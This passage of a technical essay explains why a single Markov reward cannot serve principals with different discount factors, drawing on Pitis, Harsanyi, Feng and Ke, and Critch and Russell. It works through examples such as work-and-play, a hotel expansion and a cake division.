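A designer cannot solve this by choosing better rewards for the two actions. With a single state, a Markov reward consists of one number for playing and one for working. If the number for playing is higher, the best plan is always to play, and if it is lower, always to work. If the numbers are equal, all plans tie, so no choice of numbers makes playing once and then working the only best plan, whatever the discount factor. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because an agent that plays with probability $q$ every day gets $3 - 2q$ on average, so no memoryless policy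 is worth more than 3.00. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) makes the general point that forcing a fixed policy on a problem whose best policy changes over time violates time consistency.

### Pitis's axioms

The example adds the two objectives with equal weight. Starting from general conditions on preferences, Pitis shows that other ways of combining them don't allow a Markov reward either. The principals and the agent compare prospects, each consisting of a state and the policy to follow from it, and lotteries over prospects. Below, $p$, $q$ and $r$ are such lotteries, $\succ$ means strict preference and $\sim$ means indifference. The subscript $i$ marks the preferences of a principal, and $G$ those of the agent that acts for the group.

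| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Nobody prefers each of two options to the other | If $p \succ q$, then not $q \succ p$ |
| Negative transitivity | Failures of preference carry over along a chain | If not $p \succ q$ and not $q \succ r$, then not $p \succ r$ |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third option does not change their ranking | If $p \succ q$, then $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succ \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$ for $0 < \alpha \le 1$ |
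| Continuity | No option is infinitely better or worse than another | If $p \succ q \succ r$, then $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succ q \succ \alpha' p + (1-\alpha') r$ for some $\alpha, \alpha'$ between 0 and 1 |
| Dynamic consistency | Today's ranking of what to do after an action matches the ranking once the action is over | $(s, a\Pi) \succ (s, a\Omega)$ exactly when $(T(s,a), \Pi) \succ (T(s,a), \Omega)$ |
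| Pareto indifference | If all principals are indifferent, so is the agent | If $p \sim_i q$ for every $i$, then $p \sim_G q$ |
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for any principals who meet the first five conditions | $\succ_G$ exists for every list $\succ_1, \dots, \succ_n$ |
| Sensitivity | Every principal can make a difference | For each $i$, some change in $\succ_i$ alone changes $\succ_G$ |

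The first five conditions apply to each principal and to the agent. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility. They hold exactly when lotteries are ranked by the expected value of some value function $V$. $V$ is unique apart from its scale and an added constant.

Pareto indifference is weaker than Jackson and Yariv's unanimity condition, because it applies only when every principal is indifferent between two options. Pitis chose it so that the agent could count a deviant principal's wishes negatively. For example, if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the agent may do the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

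### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that expected utility and Pareto indifference together leave only one way to combine preferences. The group's value must be a weighted sum of its members' values, possibly with an added constant:

$$V_G(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

By Pareto indifference, the group's value for a prospect can depend only on how much the prospect is worth to each member. Always playing is worth 1 under the play objective and 0 under the work objective, and always working is worth 0 and 3, in the same order. A fair coin toss between them is therefore worth 0.5 and 1.5, and the group must be indifferent between this toss and any other prospect with those values. Because the group maximizes expected utility, it values the toss halfway between always playing and always working. The same argument works for any odds, so the group's value must change linearly with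 the members' values, which makes it a weighted sum of them.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, but a stronger unanimity condition makes them positive. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi also used the indifference version in 1955. Small departures from unanimity make little difference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that if a group violates the Pareto conditions by at most a given amount, its value function differs from a weighted sum by at most half that amount.

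Harsanyi presented the theorem as support for utilitarianism. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Amartya Sen replied that it had little relevance to social ethics. The dispute is largely about whether the numbers in $V_i$ measure a person's welfare or merely represent choices between lotteries. Pitis's proof relies only on the formula, so it does not depend on who is right.

A more relevant objection is to the independence axiom. A mother who would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets a treat than choose either child herself violates this axiom. If each child cares only about the chance of getting the treat, a weighted sum of their utilities can never rank the toss above both giving the treat to one child and giving it to the other. A planner who values fair chances for their own sake therefore has a reason to reject Harsanyi's premises, and with them Pitis's result.

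### Why all the discount factors must be equal

The proof combines Harsanyi's formula with a version of the Bellman equation. For a fixed state and action, dynamic consistency implies that $V(s, a\Pi)$ and $V(T(s,a), \Pi)$ rank all lotteries over later policies in the same way. Two expected-utility functions with the same ranking can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant. The multiple is the discount factor for that step and the constant is its reward, so Pitis does not have to assume either. The axioms allow the discount factor to vary with the state and action.

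Now compare two policies that the agent might follow after taking action $a$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between their values for principal $i$, judged after the action. We can work out the difference for the agent, judged before the action, in two ways. If we discount each principal's value and then add, we get

$$w_1 \beta_1 \Delta_1 + w_2 \beta_2 \Delta_2.$$

If we add first and then apply the agent's own discount factor $d$, we get

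$$d\,(w_1 \Delta_1 + w_2 \Delta_2).$$

The two results must be equal for every pair of policies. If only principal 1 is indifferent between the policies, then $\Delta_1 = 0$ and $d$ must equal $\beta_2$. If only principal 2 is indifferent, $d$ must equal $\beta_1$.

The work-and-play example contains pairs of both kinds. The table shows three ways to continue from tomorrow:

| From tomorrow | Play's value tomorrow | Work's value tomorrow | Sum tomorrow | Sum today |
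|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: play once, then always work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.68 |
| B: work once, then always play | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| C: 90% chance of always working, 10% of always playing | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.48 |

A and B are equally good for play, so the gap between their sums depends only on work. That gap is 2.4 when judged tomorrow and 2.16 when judged today, which implies a discount factor of 0.9. A and C are equally good for work, so the gap between their sums depends only on play. That gap is 0.4 when judged tomorrow and 0.2 when judged today, which implies a factor of 0.5. The agent cannot have both factors at the same step.

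To find such pairs in general, Pitis uses unrestricted domain to pick two principals who rank three policies in opposite orders. By continuity, some mixture of the top and bottom policies is exactly as good as the middle one for principal 1, and a different mixture is for principal 2. Comparing the middle policy with the first mixture gives $d = \beta_2$, and comparing it with the second gives $d = \beta_1$. Sensitivity ensures that neither weight is zero, so the two principals must have the same discount factor. But unrestricted domain allows their discount factors to differ, so no method of combining preferences can meet all the conditions.

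If all the discount factors are equal, the difficulty disappears, and a weighted sum of the principals' rewards will do.

### The premise that preferences ignore history

The proof uses the same weights before and after the action. Pitis points out that this depends on a premise missing from the list of axioms. A prospect consists of a state and a policy, with no record of how the agent reached that state. To compare prospects that begin in different states, Pitis imagines someone choosing between them behind a "veil of ignorance", before finding out where they will start. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to all prospects together and gives the same weights in every state.

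If the weights after the action, $w_i'$, can instead depend on what has happened, the two calculations agree whenever $w_i \beta_i = d\, w_i'$ for each principal. This rule kept Constantine and Patience consistent, so an agent that keeps track of past discounting can serve both principals.

The theorem therefore shows that one Markov reward is not enough to serve people with different discount factors, because a Markov reward ignores history by definition. It does not show that rational agents cannot serve them. In the example, the single state is enough for an agent that cares only about play, which would always play, or only about work, which would always work. An agent that cares about both also needs to know whether it has already played.

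Zuber's theorem about private consumption has a similar premise, but *The aggregation of preferences* states it explicitly as history independence and covers choices both with and without uncertainty. Jackson and Yariv consider only known streams of common consumption, without lotteries. They need smooth utility functions instead, because their three-date bargain relies on very small changes in consumption. Pitis uses lotteries, so his theorem does not need smoothness and can cover indivisible choices, such as whether to work or play. Jackson and Yariv conclude that a group meeting their conditions must have a dictator, a single member whose preferences it follows, whereas Pitis's sensitivity condition excludes dictators from the start. Without that condition, the agent could adopt one principal's reward and discount factor.

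### Whether weaker assumptions would help

Pitis's proof picks principals who want opposite things, so we might hope that people with the same goals could share a reward. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, show that this can fail even if the principals always receive identical rewards. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year they do so, each loses $1 million instead of earning anything, and each earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. In millions of dollars, the plans are worth:

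| When they expand | To Alice | To Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Neither owner would choose to wait exactly two years, but this plan has the highest sum. The state before the expansion does not record how long they have waited. An agent that made a new plan every year would therefore always decide to wait two more years, and the hotel would never expand. A memoryless policy can also expand with a fixed probability each year. The best probability is about 19%, which gives a value of 13.68. This is better than expanding at once or never, but less than 14.11.

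A designer who settles for a memoryless policy does not always get an easier problem. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with two principals and identical rewards. No known method can therefore solve every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time.

Operations researchers studied sums with several discount factors well before Pitis. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that in some problems with finitely many states and actions, every memoryless policy, even a randomized one, falls short of the best policy by at least some fixed amount. Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Mixed Criteria* that several discount factors can arise without differences in patience, for example when manufacturing costs and the price of computing power fall at different rates. These results take the sum as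 given, while Pitis shows why an agent acting for several people should maximize such a sum.

Without continuity, the agent could follow one principal and consult the other only to break ties, as Constantine and Patience could. Without negative transitivity, it could leave some options unranked. In that case, according to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, Pareto indifference leads to a set of weighted sums instead of one. This may describe a divided group more accurately, but it gives the designer several value functions and no single reward.

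Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If Alice and Bob disagree about whether the expansion will succeed, Pitis suggests using the agent's probabilities for both of them. This is reasonable if the agent is better informed, but the agent would then act on preferences that Alice and Bob might not recognize as theirs.

Research on agents that serve several goals already allows for different discount factors. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) models an agent that uses software tools, gives each objective its own discount factor, and keeps the objectives' totals separate. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists differences in time preference as one of the problems that methods for maximizing a group's welfare do not yet handle.

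### Other goals that no Markov reward can express

Even when principals have the same discount factor, a designer can combine their rewards into one Markov reward only in limited ways. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that one Markov reward can then rank all policies as the designer wants only if the desired ranking follows a weighted sum of the principals' separate values.

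This excludes most rules that protect the worst-off principal. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses which of two principals gets one unit of reward, and aims to maximize the lower of their two totals. Its best choice depends on who has received more so far, which a Markov reward cannot take into account. Together, the two theorems imply that the only compromise one Markov reward can express is a weighted sum, and only if the principals have equal discount factors.

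Even a single principal can have goals that no Markov reward can express. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually describe such caution by applying a curved function to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can reproduce the effect of a curved function on every possible history. An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" is also difficult to express because it concerns what the agent could do, not only what it does. A designer can write a suitable reward for one known environment, but in general no single reward works in every environment.

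*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that Markov rewards are limited even when there is only one person and no risk. Suppose an agent moves between two states and has the same two actions in each. The designer wants it to use a different action in each state, and either of the two policies that do this is acceptable. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore make only the two acceptable policies optimal. For the same reason, a Markov reward cannot express the task "pick any direction and keep to it" for a robot on a grid if the state records only the robot's position.

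Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. These failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Under their theorem, some tasks remain impossible to express even if the designer can choose the discount factor as well as the reward.

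These results test the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a theorem by Bowling and colleagues that gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences over policies. The preferences must satisfy the four axioms of expected utility and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, which in effect requires a single discount factor at each step. The sum of work and play satisfies the first four but fails the fifth. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must also rule out goals that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale.

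The work-and-play example differs from most of these cases because each objective has an ordinary Markov reward of its own, and the trouble starts only when we add them. The example also fails an easier test, which requires only that the reward make the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate observe that some Markov reward can do this for any deterministic, memoryless policy. For instance, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy prescribes in each state and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate consider this test too weak, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the others correctly. But even this method cannot produce the best plan for work and play, because an agent that plays once and then always works has to remember that it has played.

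## How an agent can stay consistent by remembering past discounting

An agent can carry out the best plan for work and play (play once, then always work) if its weights change over time. Pitis follows the impossibility result with a theorem showing that the agent's preferences can satisfy all the axioms, whatever the principals' discount factors, if those preferences may depend on what has already happened. After every step, the agent must multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor, the same rule that kept Constantine and Patience consistent.

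In the example, the weights on play and work both start at 1, and after one day they fall to 0.5 and 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned. If both weights had stayed at 1, it would have played again.

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Gain from playing that day | Gain from working that day |
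|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.197 |

The agent's combined reward is no longer Markov, because playing for a day earns 0.5 on the first day but 0.25 on the second.

### One stored number for each principal

A designer can make the combined reward Markov again by adding information to the state. Storing the entire history would work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With ten states and three actions, there can be about 590 trillion different histories of ten steps. Pitis's rule needs only one extra number $y_i$ for each principal. It starts at 1, and after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ it becomes

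$$y_i \leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\beta_i(s,a)}{d(s,a)},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the principal's discount factor for that step and $d$ is the agent's own. The principal's current weight is the initial weight times $y_i$. An agent that knows the state and these numbers can ignore the rest of the past.

If the discount factors are constant, $y_i$ after $t$ steps is simply $(\beta_i/d)^t$, so the agent needs only a clock. Feinberg and Shwartz had already used a clock to turn problems with several discount factors into ordinary ones with a single factor. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, explains the conversion. If $\beta_1$ is the largest discount factor, the agent discounts everything at $\beta_1$ and uses the reward

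$$\tilde R(s,t,a) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\beta_i}{\beta_1}\right)^{t} R_i(s,a).$$

For work and play, this gives a single discount factor of 0.9. A day of work always earns 0.3, while a day of play earns 0.5 at first, then 0.278, then 0.154.

Pitis describes the solution as keeping track of past play so that the agent gets no reward for repeating it. But with constant discount factors, the play objective loses its weight as time passes, whether or not the agent has played. Suppose a power cut forces the agent to work on the first day. On the second day, playing would add 0.25 and working 0.27, so the agent works then and on every later day, and never plays. Constantine's preferences would likewise lose their weight if the couple had nothing to decide for ten days.

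The agent's past behavior matters if discount factors depend on states or actions. Suppose work's discount factor is 0.9 after a day of work but 0.6 after a day of play, because some clients leave when nobody answers them. After two days, work's weight is 0.81 if the agent worked on both, 0.54 if it worked on one, and 0.36 if it played on both. The agent can't work out this weight from the elapsed time alone, so it has to store the weight, but it still doesn't need the full history.

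Designers can easily overlook an agent's need to keep track of even the time. In 2019, Fedus and colleagues tried to build hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Time and Risk* criticizes their attempt for ignoring the need for policies that change with time. Since a hyperbolic discount function can be an average of many exponential ones, an agent that uses it faces the same difficulty as an agent with many principals.

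Pitis's rule needs only the discount factors, but some goals require the agent to store information that is harder to obtain. For example, an agent that protects the worse-off of two principals has to know how much each has received so far. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026), agents that store accumulated rewards still need the rewards, or a model that predicts them, after deployment. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the general problem by adding a "preference memory" to the state, and works out when a small memory is enough.

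A designer can also avoid combining the principals' values in advance. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach, giving each objective its own discount factor and looking for policies where no small change would improve every objective at once. Somebody must then choose among these policies, which again raises the problem of how to weight the principals' values.

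### When the most patient principal takes over

An agent that counts time steps forever has infinitely many states to plan for. Feinberg and Shwartz proved that the agent can eventually stop counting if the original problem has finitely many states and actions. From some step onwards, an optimal policy depends only on the original problem's state and uses only actions that are best for the principal with the largest discount factor. If several actions are equally good for that principal, the policy uses those that are best for the principal with the next largest factor, and so on.

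Carmon gives a way to estimate when this happens. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest loss that the most patient principal can suffer from a single wrong action. For every other principal $i$, let $G_i$ be the largest gap, from any one state, between the best and worst totals that this principal could get. The most patient principal is in control by the first step $n$ at which

$$\sum_{i \ge 2} \left(\frac{\beta_i}{\beta_1}\right)^{n} G_i < \varepsilon.$$

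Beyond that step, everything the other principals could gain is worth less than the most patient principal's smallest possible loss.

The estimate is exact for Alice and Bob's hotel, where Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Putting off the expansion for a year costs Alice \$0.67 million. Bob's total can range from \$2 million to \$4.5 million, and the importance of this \$2.5 million gap relative to Alice's loss halves every year. After one year the gap counts as \$1.25 million, and after two as \$0.625 million, which is less than Alice's loss. The agent must therefore expand the hotel within two years, and the best plan is to expand after exactly two. For work and play, the same calculation gives a limit of three days, but the agent switches to work after one.

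The takeover can take hundreds of steps if the discount factors are as close as 0.99 and 0.98. It may never be complete if there are infinitely many possible actions, because $\varepsilon$ can then be zero. For example, Constantine and Patience could burn any amount of their shared heating oil, so they kept moving closer to Patience's preferred rate without ever reaching it.

There may be no best plan if one principal cares only about the long-run average. Suppose the work objective depends only on the share of days that the agent works in the long run. Another day of play always increases the play objective without changing the work objective, but playing forever reduces average work to zero. The agent should therefore stop playing eventually, yet it can always do better by stopping a day later. Feinberg and Shwartz regard sums of discounted rewards as easier to handle partly because they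 avoid this problem when there are finitely many states and actions.

Bahmani and colleagues based a practical algorithm on the most patient principal's eventual takeover. It first finds the agent's long-run policy, with less patient principals breaking ties. It then works out where departing from that policy in the early steps would raise the principals' combined total, and stops once no departure could help. The resulting policy depends on the state and a step counter. As long as the discount factors are not extremely close, the algorithm finds the best possible policy in polynomial time, whereas finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. Giving the agent a counter therefore improves the result and makes planning easier.

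Tests of the algorithm used randomly generated problems with two actions in each state. With two principals, the running time grew linearly as the number of states rose to 2,000. Larger tests had six principals and up to 100,000 states. With two principals and 30 states, the algorithm took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, and about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other. But the algorithm starts with a complete description of the environment, so these tests do not show how easily an agent could learn such a policy by trial and error.

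### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem determines how the ratio between the principals' weights must change, but not the agent's own discount factor $d$. The options Pitis mentions include using the largest of the principals' factors, which is 0.9 in the work and play example, and rescaling the weights so that they always add up to one. If the two weights start at 0.5 each, rescaling makes the agent's factor 0.70 on the first day and 0.757 on the second. Pitis calls the choice of $d$ a normative question and does not answer it.

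The value of $d$ does not affect the choices of an agent that follows the theorem's rule, because changing $d$ multiplies all the weights at a given moment by the same number. The value of $d$ matters only for comparisons between different times or histories, such as whether the principals are better off on Friday than they were on Monday.

Those comparisons matter when later preferences also deserve some influence. Under the theorem's rule, the weights on the first day determine every later decision, much like a dictatorship of the first generation. Pitis doubts that people should have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. Giving every generation a fixed positive weight in one large sum would not help much, because if there are infinitely many generations and their utilities are bounded, some finite number of early generations will in effect decide everything.

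A designer could ignore dates and choose the memoryless policy with the highest average value over the states that the agent visits. In the work-and-play example, that policy is to work every day, which is worth 3.00 judged from any day. But if the agent plays once before it starts working, the plan is worth 3.20 on the first day and still 3.00 on every later day. Treating all dates alike therefore gives up a first-day gain of 0.20 that would make no later day worse.

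### Resetting the weights and letting the past fade

Pitis proposes two compromises between the first date and later ones. One is N-step commitment, in which the agent follows the consistent rule for $N$ steps, then resets every $y_i$ to 1 and starts again. The first date loses little from this because it gives the distant future almost no weight. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the first day's total is already about 3.09, which is more than any memoryless policy can achieve, whatever happens afterwards.

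With regular resets, the agent plays once every $N$ days. Judged on the first day, this is worth 2.78 if $N$ is 5, 3.04 if it is 10 and 3.19 if it is 30. A five-day window is worse than always working, but a 30-day window gives almost the full 3.20.

An agent that uses N-step commitment is inconsistent at every reset. On the first day, it wants to work on all later days, but it plays again when the window ends. Within each window, the preferences held on its first day determine all of the agent's actions, so people whose preferences change the day after a reset must wait until the next one for the agent to take the change into account.

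The other compromise, historical discounting, replaces the sudden resets with a gradual change. Here $y_i$ starts at the principal's initial weight and serves as the weight itself. After each step it becomes

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\, y_i\,\frac{\beta_i}{d} + (1-\eta)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight the principal would get if the agent started afresh now, and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\eta$ is 1, the agent follows the theorem's rule and keeps every plan. If $\eta$ is 0, it replans at every step and ignores the past. In between, earlier preferences still count, but less and less as time passes.

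To show the effect, Pitis supposes that preferences change over the first ten days. The weight on play gradually moves to an objective that values occasional play. This new objective has a discount factor of 0.9, and a day of play earns 0.5 only if the agent has not played in the previous nine days. The weight on work does not change. The last column shows what the first day's preferences make of each plan:

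| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value judged on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.163 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With $\eta$ at 1, the agent never adapts to the new preferences. Once those preferences have settled, always working is worth 3.00, while playing immediately and then every tenth day would be worth 3.31. With $\eta$ at 0.95, the agent does start to play every tenth day, and the first day's total is only 0.037 lower. But it doesn't start until day 25, so it ignores what people now want for about two weeks after their preferences have settled.

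Historical discounting gives up some consistency at every step, and the loss is serious if $\eta$ is too low. Suppose preferences do not change and the agent's own discount factor is 0.9. The agent then plays only once if $\eta$ is above 0.9, but for several days if it is between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.6 or below, it plays forever. Judged on any day, always playing gives a total of 1.00, while always working would have given 3.00. Historical discounting therefore cannot be Pareto efficient for such low values, although Pitis describes it that way.

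The agent's own discount factor, $d$, now affects its behaviour too, because the formula adds old weights to new ones and so depends on their scale. If $\eta$ is 0.64 and $d$ is 0.9, the agent plays for three days and then always works. If $d$ is 1, the value Pitis uses to check the theorem on this example, the agent plays forever. A designer who adopts historical discounting therefore has to choose $d$, which the theorem leaves open.

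### Weights that follow the accuracy of beliefs

Principals who disagree about what will happen also have a reason to want changing weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) study an agent that acts for such principals. Both papers prove that a policy is efficient only if the agent multiplies each principal's initial weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed. The agent must also use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal.

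In their example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, again named Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from an equal split.

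No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is between a third and two-thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Above that range Alice always gets the whole cake, and below it Bob does. Critch and Russell show that breaking ties by colour at the boundaries does not produce the policy either. With changing weights, a red cake raises Alice's share from 50% to 90%. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 in the robot's sum, more than the 20 from splitting it.

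Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated grid with two goals. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would go astray. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successes in a row, the first principal's relative weight was about six times as high as at the start, so the agent turned towards goal 1. When moves could go astray, the agent's first move did so. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

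A principal whose weight falls may be tempted to withdraw. Desai and colleagues estimated what the second principal expected from the agent as it moved. The estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Discounting also shifts weight between principals, but they can foresee those shifts from the start. If principals differ in both patience and beliefs, their weights shift for both reasons, as they do for the traders in Blume and Easley's market.

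Pitis objects that rewarding accurate beliefs in this way is wasteful if the agent knows more than its principals, and would rather try to bring their beliefs together. The cake example supports this. Alice and Bob expect 54 between them from the bet only because each expects to win. Whatever the cake's colour, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas splitting it would give them a total of 40.

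## Restoring consistency with weaker unanimity or one common discount rate

An agent whose weights on its members change over time keeps its plans, but it treats the same choice differently on different days. A planner who wants to keep plans and also treat the same choice alike every day needs a single constant discount factor. Such a planner must either follow one member or sometimes refuse a change that all the members want. Several economists accept these refusals, arguing that some unanimous wishes should not bind a planner.

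### Asking later generations too

When a government plans for a century, most of the people who will live with the results do not exist yet. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, therefore count future people as members of society. Under their condition, intergenerational Pareto, the planner has to prefer one plan to another only if every member of every present and future generation prefers it. In their example, a selfish generation agrees to sacrifice the environment to consume more. Ordinary unanimity would oblige the planner to agree, but the weaker condition lets the planner refuse because the plan hurts later generations.

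In their model, each person lives for one period, cares about common consumption in that period and all later ones, and has one child with the same discount factor and felicity function. Suppose there are two family lines with a common felicity function, a patient one with a discount factor of 0.8 and an impatient one with 0.5, and the planner uses 0.9. A change adds 0.805 units of felicity now, removes 1.8 in the next period and adds 1 in the period after. It is worth 0.005 to the living member of the patient line and 0.155 to the living member of the impatient one, but −0.005 to the planner, who rejects it. The children miss the first gain, so for them the change is a loss of 1.8 followed by a gain of 1, worth −1.0 in the patient line and −1.3 in the impatient one. Because the generations disagree, unanimity across them does not require the planner to accept the change.

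By Harsanyi's theorem, a planner who meets the condition must add up the utilities of all members of all generations, with no negative weights. Feng and Ke also require every weight to be positive, so that the planner ignores nobody. In the example, the planner can give each living member a weight of 0.5. People who live $t$ periods later then get a weight of $0.05 \times 0.9^{t-1}$ in the patient line and $0.2 \times 0.9^{t-1}$ in the impatient one. The table shows how much each group contributes to the value of a unit of felicity:

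| Periods from now | Living, patient line | Descendants, patient line | Living, impatient line | Descendants, impatient line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.302 | 0.729 |

The living discount the future faster than a planner with a discount factor of 0.9, so the planner makes up the difference by giving weight to their descendants. Descendants in the impatient line get four times as much weight because they have a larger difference to make up. In general, if a line has a discount factor $\beta$ and its living member has weight $w$, a planner with discount factor $d$ can give the people who live $t$ periods later a weight of $w(d-\beta)d^{t-1}$.

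In the next period, the planner recalculates the totals, giving each member then alive a weight of 0.5. The totals are again 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, so the planner keeps the old plan.

Adding descendants to a group can remove its present bias, which adding more contemporaries never does. Feng and Ke explain that someone born in the next period places no value on the present one, and so is in effect infinitely patient about the delay between the two. This patience offsets the bias that comes from averaging the preferences of living people.

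The drawback is that the planner may overrule everyone alive, even on a simple choice. Given a choice between 10 now and 12 in the next period, both living members prefer the 10, because they value the later 12 at only 9.6 and 6. The planner values it at 10.8, so the planner chooses to wait.

### How patient the planner must be

The formula for descendants' weights gives negative numbers if the planner is less patient than a line, but when lines have the same felicity, a positive weight in one can offset a negative weight in another. A planner with a discount factor of 0.7 needs a total weight of 0.7 on the next period. With equal weights on the lines, the living contribute 0.65 and their children supply the remaining 0.05. Six periods ahead, however, the living member of the patient line alone would contribute 0.131, which exceeds the planner's total of 0.118, so the descendants' combined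 contribution would have to be negative.

Giving that member less weight postpones the problem. If the plan has a final date, a small enough positive weight postpones it past that date. Feng and Ke therefore prove that, when members discount exponentially and share a felicity function, a planner with a finite horizon can use any factor above the lowest one in the group, here 0.5, and no others. This gives the patient very little protection. If a planner with a factor of 0.7 looks 100 periods ahead, the living member of the patient line must have less than two millionths of the total weight given to living members.

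Feng and Ke show that over an infinite horizon, a planner who gives everyone positive weight cannot have a lower discount factor than the most patient member, however small that member's weight. Even at a weight of 1%, the patient member's contribution exceeds the planner's total after 35 periods. Any discount factor above the most patient member's and below 1 will work. Pakhnin's claim that the planner only has to be more patient than the least patient member is false for the endless streams to which he applies it.

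For infinite horizons with a common felicity function, Feng and Ke had to assume that the planner uses a weighted sum. *Utilitarianism and social discounting with countably many generations* (Feng, Ke and McMillan, 2022) derives this sum from unanimity under some additional assumptions and shows that its weights are unique.

Differences in taste raise the threshold to the highest factor even for short plans. Suppose the patient line cares only about parks and the impatient one only about roads, and the planner gives both lines equal weight. A planner with a factor of 0.7 must give parks in the next period a weight of 0.35. The living member of the patient line already contributes 0.4, and members of the other line do not care about parks, so only a negative weight on the patient member's child could lower the total to 0.35. Feng and Ke prove that the threshold rises to the highest factor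 whenever the members' felicity functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

If several lines share each taste, the planner must be more patient than the least patient line in every taste group. For instance, suppose lines with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 want parks, and lines with factors of 0.6 and 0.7 want roads. The least patient lines in the two groups have factors of 0.5 and 0.6, so the threshold for a finite plan is 0.6. When members are present-biased, the same thresholds apply to their long-run discount factors, provided the horizon is long enough.

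Feng and Ke consider independent tastes the normal case and conclude that their result can justify a near-zero social discount rate, like Stern's. That follows if at least one person is almost as patient as Stern. But the condition sets only a minimum for the social discount factor. In the two-line example, 0.81 and 0.999 both satisfy it, and in a country of millions, one unusually patient citizen could raise the minimum for everyone. The planner still needs another reason to choose a particular rate.

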